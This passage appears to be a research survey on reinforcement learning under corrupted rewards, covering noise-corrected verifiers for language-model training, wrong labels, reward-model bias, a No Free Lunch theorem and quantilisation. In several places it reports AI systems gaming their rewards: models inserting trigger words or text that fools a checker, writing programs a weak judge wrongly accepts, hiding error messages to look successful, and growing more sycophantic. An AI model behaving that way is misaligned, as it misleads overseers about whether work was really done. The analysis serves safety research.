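In the earlier example with 60% errors, suppose a true 2 always reads as 2. The corrected values for readings of 0, 1 and 2 are then −3, 7 and 2. Action X averages 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1, and action Y averages 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. Both averages equal the true rewards, which the mean, median and mode of the raw readings all failed to recover.

The correction makes rewards more variable. Action X now earns either 7 or −3, although its true reward is always 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix. For a yes-or-no reward the determinant is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the factor is about 2.8 for the cheaper robot and 100 for a sensor with two flip rates of 0.45. If the flip rates add up to exactly 1, the reading has the same distribution whatever the true reward is, and the formula divides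 by zero. A reward predictor is useful here because it averages the corrected rewards, which reduces their variance around the right mean. Wang and colleagues found that using a predictor with the correction often led to faster learning or higher scores than the correction alone.

The correction helped most in the CartPole test with 70% of rewards flipped, where agents trained on the raw rewards learned to drop the pole. It changes an observed reward of +1 to 5.67 and leaves −1 unchanged, so the average reward per step is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1. When the correction used the true flip rates, the five algorithms kept the pole up for 87 to 195 steps, compared with 12 to 57 without correction.

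For a yes-or-no reward, the correction only shifts and rescales the observed rewards. It can therefore change which policy is best only when episodes can end early, the flip rates add up to more than 1, or different parts of the task have different flip rates. With three or more reward levels, it can also fix rankings that the noise reversed.

### Where the flip rates come from

Designers rarely know a sensor's flip rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. For each state-action pair, they collect the observed rewards and treat the most common one as the true reward. They then pool all pairs with the same presumed true reward and count how often each of the other rewards was observed. The same screen rarely recurs exactly in Atari games, so there they treat neighbouring frames as one state.

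The vote works only if the true reward for each pair is fixed. If the sensor reads 1 for a pair 60% of the time, the true reward could always be 1 and the sensor wrong 40% of the time, or the sensor could be perfect and the true reward 1 only 60% of the time. The correct reading must also be the most common one, as it must for the mode. On CartPole with 30% of rewards flipped, using the estimated error rates raised one algorithm's average from 169 steps to the maximum of 200. Wang and colleagues also report good scores with estimated rates when 70% of rewards are flipped, but the vote alone does not explain them, because the most common reading is then wrong.

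The correction also can't use the fact that similar situations tend to have similar rewards, even when the rates are known, because it replaces every reading of a given value with the same number, whatever the state and action. Chen and colleagues suggest this is one reason it did worse than an uncorrected algorithm on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, even with the true confusion matrix.

### The same correction in language-model training

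Many language models now learn mathematics and programming from an automatic checker, called a verifier, that marks each answer right or wrong. Verifiers make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". For a verifier, the quantity 1 − e₊ − e₋ is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends estimating this difference early, because more training will not help if it is zero or negative.

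*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) applies the flip-rate formula to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. The flip-rate correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so the subtraction and division cancel it out. The paper therefore either uses Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, or divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise.

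To find the flip rates, they held out 20% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers, then counted how often a reward model misjudged the answers. One reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. A small Llama model trained on its judgments reached 52.5% accuracy without correction and 59.2% with it, the largest gain they report with a real reward model. The other three gains on mathematics under Dr. GRPO ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

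With one pair of flip rates for all questions, Dr. GRPO still subtracts the constant, so the correction only divides every advantage by 1 − e₊ − e₋. In the 59.2% case that number is about 0.59, which makes every advantage 1.7 times as large. Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and apart from the overall size of the updates, the correction has the same effect as reducing that penalty by 41%. This fits the paper's theory, in which noise weakens the reward relative to a fixed penalty and so lowers final accuracy. But the correction does not help the model tell a wrongly accepted answer from a rightly accepted one.

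One of their comparisons also suggests that the smaller gains are uncertain. Under standard GRPO, applying the formula without adjusting the standard deviation leaves the advantages unchanged, so it should not affect accuracy. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but the 3.7-point drop looks more like variation between runs. Two of the four Dr. GRPO gains on mathematics are smaller than that drop.

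In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) used the formula to train agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. A vision-language model looks at the final screenshot and judges whether the agent has completed the task. To measure the model's flip rates, they set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks, labelled whether the agent had actually completed each one, and calculated separate rates for macOS, Windows and Linux. On Linux, the model missed about 52% of successes and accepted about 25% of failures, so 1 − e₊ − e₋ was only about 0.23.

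| Operating system | Success before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

These figures come from agents trained separately for each system. Within one system, the correction again only shifts and rescales the reward, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in expectation, such a change makes no difference to this kind of training. The gains may come from the larger scale of the rewards, from the negative reward now given for failure, or from chance. Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that the flip rates may drift, because as an agent improves, it will reach screens where the evaluator makes different mistakes.

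A "forward" correction by Cai and colleagues (2025) needs less information. It requires only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Designers can estimate that rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second, smaller verifier. When the verifier wrongly rejected answers because of their format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

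### When the flip rates differ from case to case

All these corrections use one set of noise rates for a whole task or a large part of it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on noise that varies between questions. They gave half of the mathematics questions in a training set an incorrect reference answer, taken from the model's own mistakes, and applied the correction with the true noise rates. The correction gave no consistent improvement over plain GRPO on the same data. Real mistakes produced a similar result. They checked 600 database-query tasks by hand and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original tasks with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones.

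The correction fails because the verifier's errors depend on whether the reference answer is right. If the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the wrong answer that matches the reference. It makes neither mistake when the reference is right, so error rates averaged over all questions describe neither kind of question. The correction uses only the verdict, so it treats a wrongly accepted answer exactly like a rightly accepted one, and the wrong answer still earns the highest reward for its question.

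Could an algorithm estimate separate flip rates for every state-action pair? Suppose one pair reads 1 on 70% of occasions, and its true reward is fixed at either 0 or 1. There are two explanations:

- The true reward is 1 and e₊ = 0.3.
- The true reward is 0 and e₋ = 0.7.

Both produce the same distribution of readings, so no amount of data from this pair can distinguish them. Other pairs help only if they share its flip rates. In the cheaper robot's flat, the sensor reads 1 on 70% of occasions for some pairs and on 10% for the rest. If one sensor error model covers all the pairs, and the sensor reads 1 more often when there is dirt, the true reward must be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, which gives flip rates of 30% and 10%. If every pair may have its own rates, each new pair adds one observed frequency but also an unknown true reward and unknown flip rates, so adding pairs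 cannot determine the true rewards.

Assuming that every flip rate is below one half would identify the true reward, because a frequency of 70% would then imply a true reward of 1. This is the majority vote's assumption applied to each pair separately. It allows the rates to vary but rules out any state where the sensor is usually wrong.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds some clean feedback, because noisy feedback alone isn't enough to determine such rates. Its reward model learns from yes-or-no labels for individual answers. A second network predicts two flip rates for each prompt and answer, and the algorithm uses them to correct the noisy label with the same formula as before. It then compares the corrected examples with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of examples so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is larger when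 the labels differ or when the texts have different meanings. Training adjusts the predicted flip rates to reduce the total mismatch, so a noisy example should end up with a label like those of similar clean examples. Finally, the reward model trains on all the noisy data with a loss corrected by these rates.

Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean in each of three datasets and flipped labels in the rest, with a different probability for each example. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained (R²), where 1 is perfect and a negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

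| Dataset | No correction | One flip rate for all | Flip rates for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

The single rate was also the same for false positives and false negatives, which may explain part of the gap. The best competing method, which also used clean data, scored 0.291 on HelpSteer. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets but not the lowest absolute error. On HelpSteer its average absolute error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the best method. A language model trained with the corrected reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF reached a safety score of 0.794 on one benchmark, up from 0.665 without correction.

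These flips were artificial, and their probabilities came from another reward model's scores. The noise therefore varied with the content of the answers in a way that a similar network could learn. Real errors might follow a pattern that is absent from the clean 5%. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has tested either the forward correction or El Mansouri and colleagues' method against false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

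CleanRM also requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 1 for every example, so it can't correct the readings in the shower. The sensor there reads 1 whether the true reward is 0 or 1, so e₊ is 0, e₋ is 1, and the denominator of the correction is zero. Even a designer who knew the exact flip rates could not recover the true reward from these readings, because they don't depend on it.

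## Do language models trained on wrong rewards show the same split between random and systematic error?

Language models broadly show the same split. If a checker's mistakes are random, a model usually learns more slowly but still learns the right thing. If the mistakes consistently favour certain wrong answers, training reinforces those answers. But some models improve even when most of their labels are wrong, and others fail under fairly mild random noise, so the type of error doesn't fully explain the results.

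### How a language model learns from a checker

The reward here is the verifier's verdict, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics the verifier compares the final answer with a stored reference answer, and in programming it runs tests. GRPO scores the answers to one question against each other, giving each the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. Then m and s are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

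The reward is wrong when the verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejects a right one (a false negative). This can happen because the verifier makes a mistake or because the reference answer is wrong.

These experiments mostly train on raw verdicts, without a separate reward predictor. They are still relevant to the argument about predictors, because a well-fitted predictor gives every policy the same expected reward as the raw verdicts.

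### Random flips shrink the update but keep its direction

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs. Their main model was Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained it on 374 problems with three tests each and scored it by the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In the main experiment, they took each group of 16 programs and, with probability p, swapped passes and failures in all of the group's test results. They made a new random draw each time a problem came up.

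An inverted group has rewards 1 − rᵢ and average 1 − m, while its standard deviation is still s. Each advantage therefore changes sign:

A′ᵢ = ((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / s = −Aᵢ

Averaging over the chance of a flip gives

E[A′ᵢ] = (1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

When verdicts are flipped with probability p = 0.3, a right answer with a true advantage of +1 gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, or +0.4 on average. The expected update is 40% of its normal size but points the same way. In general, flips multiply the expected update by 1 − 2p, which is 1 − e₊ − e₋ with both flip rates equal to p, so the update vanishes at p = 0.5 and reverses above it. Strictly speaking, flips below p = 0.5 are an order-preserving error rather than random noise, since the average verdict for a true reward R is p + (1 − 2p)R.

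| Groups flipped | 1 − 2p | Best score, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.487 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

The score falls much more slowly than 1 − 2p, as expected if the factor mainly affects the speed of learning and training lasts long enough. But variation between runs could mask small losses. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the change late in training extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model also improved at 50% noise, where the verdicts carry no information, because the flips didn't affect the formatting penalty. A program outside a proper code block always reduced the reward by 0.25, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

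The factor of 1 − 2p is exact only before clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far one update can change the probability of an answer.

The final score also depends on whether the programs in a group share their flips. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of programs individually, the score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for shared flips and 0.884 without noise. On another model, GLM4 9B, the gap was wider, at 0.835 against 0.895, although several of these figures come from only one or two runs. One likely reason is the extra variance. If all 16 programs are right, a shared flip makes every reward 0 and every advantage stays at 0. A single flip gives one right program an advantage of −3.9 and the other 15 about +0.26. These errors cancel out over many groups, but until then they disturb the learning.

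*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that GRPO completely cancels the average effect of symmetric flips. On average, flips only shift and rescale the reward, and GRPO's normalization would cancel both changes if it were applied to the average reward. But GRPO normalizes the individual 0 and 1 verdicts it receives, so an inverted group still contributes −A and the factor of 1 − 2p remains.

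Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the final score was 0.869. With a judge of 4 billion, the score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the smaller judge's approvals were wrong. We would expect this pattern if the model being trained was learning to write programs that the judge wrongly accepted, although a single run can't establish that.

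### Wrong labels that the model already favours

Zhu and Kang used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, and these cause errors that do not average out. Earlier work had reported that such labels did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the same dataset could not serve as noise, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed those questions and kept 12,769.

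Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with every label wrong scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 test than when trained on correct labels. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box. Even with 10% of labels wrong, the average score fell by 1.5 points, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

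Yet the average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. For example, suppose the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average reward is 0.2 if the label is correct and 0.5, or 150% higher, if the label is that wrong answer. With the wrong label, a typical group gives the wrong answer an advantage of +1 and the right answer an advantage of −1, and the next group for that question has the same bias.

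Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop. Training rewards the model for what it already does, so it does little to push the model toward anything else. The model's answers became less varied, and on AIME their average length fell from 1,343 tokens to 932. The noisy model solved more problems than the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem, but up to 6.1% fewer when each had several. On the database-query tasks, ordinary GRPO training on the original human labels left models 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than training on the repaired labels.

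Training can reinforce a wrong label only if the model sometimes produces it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. When a label is inactive, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that question. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests before training. After training with wrong labels that it was unlikely ever to produce, it averaged 44.5 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 36.1 when 50% were wrong.

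The results with random numbers are harder to explain. When Zhu and Kang assigned each question a random whole number as its answer, the model's accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below its starting level. Each question kept the same random number, so this is systematic corruption in the sense used here. Perhaps the model occasionally guessed the number, and training rewarded the guess.

### False positives do more harm than false negatives

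The studies so far differ in their tasks and models as well as their noise. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only the error. Its models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task where a program can check answers perfectly, and it built specific faults into that program.

Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did consistent false negatives, even extreme ones. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

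Consistent false positives had worse effects. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and fell to 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker.

The bias b explains why wrongly rejecting right answers has a different effect from wrongly accepting wrong ones. A false negative lowers the reward for some right answers, but as long as another right answer still earns a 1, the policy with the highest observed reward is correct, because no wrong answer earns a 1. A false positive lets wrong answers earn a 1 too, so a policy can get a perfect observed reward and be wrong every time. A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error.

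Rewarding "python" did much more damage than rewarding "Certainly". Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with the conditional advantage, their term for the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Answers that opened with "Certainly" went on to do the arithmetic properly, but answers with "python" contained imitation code followed by a made-up output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad method. How often the trigger appeared before training mattered too, since a rare trigger that tended to come with wrong answers usually died out.

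The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low made learning stall. A stricter checker that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse result, probably because it pushed all the answers in that direction.

### Does the type of noise explain why the studies disagree?

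The split between random and systematic error explains most of the conflict between Plesner and colleagues, who found an imperfect verifier good enough, and Zhu and Kang, who found noisy data destructive. The flips in the programming experiment changed from visit to visit and favoured no particular program, whereas the wrong mathematics labels never changed and favoured answers the model already gave. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two studies in the same way. The decimal experiments support this explanation better than either study alone because they compare both types of error on one task.

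It doesn't explain the results of a third study. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used nearly the same kind of wrong label as Zhu and Kang. For each question they corrupted, they sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most frequent wrong one as the reference. They trained Qwen and Meta's Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 questions. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most results stayed close to those with clean labels. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen on the graph puzzles. Qwen models still generalized to new problems when almost all the labels were wrong.

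Random noise does not always have mild effects, either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though 1 − 2p is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Whether a model seems to learn mathematics from labels that are nearly all wrong depends partly on how success is defined. Rahman and colleagues say that a model generalizes if it improves on its own starting point, while Zhu and Kang measured how far their model fell short of one trained on clean data. Zhu and Kang's model also improved on its starting point when it had one attempt per problem, but so did a model rewarded only for its formatting, so some of the improvement doesn't require correct labels.

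The labels that remain correct may also improve the model substantially. With 90% of 2,048 labels corrupted, about 205 are still correct, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points on MATH-500 from training on just eight correctly labelled problems. A few of the corrupted labels may also be correct, since an automatic checker decided which answers were wrong, and Zhu and Kang found that such checkers make mistakes.

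Yang and colleagues offer a mechanism. A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update from a correctly labelled question can also raise the chance of a right answer to a mislabelled one. In their experiment with half the labels wrong, accuracy rose at a similar rate on both groups of questions at first, and only later did the mislabelled ones fall behind. They prove, under several assumptions, that right answers keep gaining on the wrong labels if the share of wrong labels is below

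κG_c / (κG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from clean and noisy questions, and κ measures how well a clean update carries over. For this threshold to reach 90%, κG_c must be nine times G_n. This seems possible if right answers share a method while each wrong answer is wrong in its own way, but it is a demanding condition.

The derivation for a reward predictor did not cover this, because it treated every state-action pair separately and assumed a perfect fit. A model that hasn't fitted all its wrong labels can still benefit from the correct ones. The training rewards support this explanation. The Qwen models' training reward fell as corruption increased, so they were failing to fit many of the wrong labels. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels, correct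 or not.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with 70% wrong labels improved this model but not the standard instruction-tuned Llama of the same size. This is better evidence than a comparison between two model families, because the researchers changed the model's preparation themselves.

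Some of Qwen's results may not reflect learning from the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on purely random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Clipping may amplify habits the model already has, or Qwen may have seen the test problems during its original training. Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. In either case, a higher score on that test doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. The gains on science are harder to explain by exposure to MATH-500, but they too may depend on abilities that almost any training would have brought out.

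### Do reward models inherit raters' consistent mistakes?

Reward models fitted to human judgments average out mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but not mistakes that raters share. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of raters who see only part of what happened. In one of its examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and the rater reads the output. If the output is empty, the rater has to guess whether the agent hid an error message.

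Suppose a working driver is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure. The rater then values an empty log at 0.8 and a visible error at 0. A reward model built on the assumption that the rater saw everything will score a failed installation with a hidden error well above the same failure with a visible error. An agent trained on that model is rewarded for hiding its errors, and collecting more ratings from people with the same belief won't change this.

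The paper calls this failure deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent makes its work look better than it is. An agent can also give up true reward to convince the rater that it is doing well, which is called overjustification. The experiments fitted rewards to the rater's exact choice probabilities for every pair of possible histories, so a shortage of data can't explain the errors. A second version of the algorithm accounts for what the rater could see, but it requires a correct model of the rater's beliefs, much as correcting for flip rates requires knowing them.

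Even a small error can bias a reward model if many raters share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers shifts in judgment caused by the condition raters are in while they work, which can affect many of them in the same way. It gives the example of the probability of preferring one answer rising from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds about 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' scores in the standard formula for comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the shift. With 10,000, it is about half a point, and the reward model learns the shift reliably. The paper presents this as an argument about how reward models absorb bias and does not claim to have measured a shift of that size.

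The evidence from actual reward models is less clear-cut. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and found that models' preferences about them differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. These features were unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data, which suggests that the models learned their preferences from that data. But if most people don't share a preference, the models have not simply copied a human mistake. For instance, raters may choose a longer answer because it includes a necessary step, and the reward model may learn to reward length. A reward model can therefore turn a harmless correlation in the ratings into a systematic error of its own, in addition to any errors it inherits.

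Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow such a bias from the ratings to the trained model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a belief in the user's prompt even when it is wrong. They show that a small amount of training changes the rate of agreement in the direction of its covariance with the learned reward. If the original model agrees with probability q, that covariance is

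q(1 − q) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward otherwise)

A model becomes more sycophantic whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers. Shapira and colleagues work out when biased ratings produce this gap. In their experiments, gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. Designers can apply this penalty only if they already know that raters overvalue agreement.

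## Can a predictor tell a corrupted reward from a true one?

A predictor cannot tell a corrupted reward from a true one using only states, actions and observed rewards, because worlds with opposite true rewards can produce the same observations. It also needs an assumption about the corruption, for example that it is rare, isolated or limited in total. Each assumption helps under some conditions, but a permanent fault like the one in the shower can violate all of them.

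### The No Free Lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent does badly in some world. Its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation methods.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. If the original has true reward Ṙ and corruption function C, the mirror has

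Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The mirror's corruption function first undoes the reversal of the true reward and then applies the original corruption. The observed reward is therefore the same in both worlds:

C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

The transitions are the same too, so an agent behaves the same way in both worlds. If it chooses randomly, the probabilities are the same.

Suppose the agent expects to collect a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, without discounting. In the mirror world each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the total is t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in the original world. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m, which goes to the policy that does worst in the original. The agent's regret is

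- M − G in the original world
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the largest regret any policy can have in the original world, so applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot can spend its time in the kitchen, where the sensor reads 0.8, or in the shower, where it reads 1.

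| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward, original world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward, mirror world | 0.2 | 1 |

Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the original world and 80 in the mirror world. For a robot that stays in the shower, the two values are swapped. Spending half the time in each room gives a regret of 40 in both worlds, and no strategy has a regret below 40 in both.

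### What the theorem means for predictors

A reward predictor depends only on the states, actions and observed rewards in its training data, so the same training produces the same predictor in both worlds. This holds for any network, loss or amount of data. It also holds for any corruption detector that uses only these data, such as an outlier test or a measure of disagreement among several predictors. A detector that correctly flags the shower in the original world will also flag it in the mirror world, where the reading is right.

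Reasoning with probabilities doesn't get around this. Both worlds give the data D the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

P(original | D) / P(mirror | D) = P(original) / P(mirror)

If the designers think the original world is a thousand times more likely than the alternative before seeing any rewards, it is still a thousand times more likely after a million rewards. The algorithm can use that belief but can't learn it from the rewards.

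One reply is that real corruption isn't arbitrary. For example, a flat where the shower is the dirtiest place and the kitchen sensor turns 0.2 into 0.8 is implausible. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They take it as a reason to state precisely what connection designers assume.

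### Knowing that corruption is rare is not enough

Everitt and colleagues make the natural assumption that only a few states are corrupt, at most q of the risky ones (those that the designers haven't made safe). They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there for any length of time, and that high rewards are common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

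They then consider an agent that knows all this and tries to allow for corruption. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected true reward. Even when q is only 2, in some sets of worlds that meet all these conditions this agent can have an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. An agent that maximises the observed reward can do equally badly.

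With ten risky states, the regret is 0.9. Suppose the observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles in the one it considers best, presumably the one that reads 1. But that state's true reward could be 0.1, and the true reward of the state that reads 0.1 could be 1. Only those two states would be corrupt, and high rewards would be as common as if every reading were correct. The agent would then earn 0.1 per step forever, while the best policy would earn 1.

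Settling in a different state doesn't help the agent, because whichever state it prefers, there is an allowed world where that state is worth 0.1 and another is worth 1. The proof requires the agent to have a single favourite state, but Everitt and colleagues note that almost all starting probabilities lead to one.

This result describes the worst case, and an agent whose starting probabilities suit the real world may do well. But it shows that treating the reward as evidence, rather than as the goal, doesn't by itself protect an agent from corruption. The agent also needs a way to find out which states are corrupt.

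### Choosing at random among highly rated options

The agent in the theorem does badly because it always ends up in the same state, which may be corrupt. Quantilisation avoids this by choosing at random among options that look good enough. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

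If there are N states and high rewards are common in the sense above, at least (1 − δ)N of them qualify. At most q are corrupt, and in the worst case these are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ(1 − q / ((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. If two states out of ten are corrupt, the regret bound is 0.69, which is better than 0.9 but still a weak guarantee.

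Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One faulty tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers with two versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. One version took a random action 10% of the time, and the other, softmax, chose actions with higher estimated values more often. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row is for an agent that chooses evenly among the goal tiles and the faulty tile.

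| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning received an observed reward of about 0.92 because it spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. With two or four goals, the quantilisers earned roughly the reward an even choice would give. With one goal and a higher threshold, they earned far less, so the agent can't have chosen evenly between the two tiles. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the faulty tile stays on it.

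A quantiliser randomises over states, which is different from adding randomness to the agent's actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a faulty one. An agent that picks actions at random will nearly always reach the faulty state, whereas a quantiliser picks between the two states at random and reaches the good one half the time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The comparison works only if rotten apples are rare among those the agent might pick. In the flat, the rarity of corrupted states depends on how the designers divide the flat into states. If the short circuit happens anywhere in the bathroom, and the bathroom covers a hundred states, a random choice among states with high readings will often pick a bathroom state.

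Quantilisation also reduces the reward an agent earns when the training reward is correct, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the protection is unlikely to justify this loss. The size of the loss depends on the task. In the CoastRunners boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could give up about that much observed reward and choose from a large range of winning policies. Their simpler version relies on the agent being able to earn reward by staying in one state, which few tasks allow. Their general version chooses among policies that get their rewards from different states, but it has to evaluate every policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

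### Smooth rewards and isolated spikes

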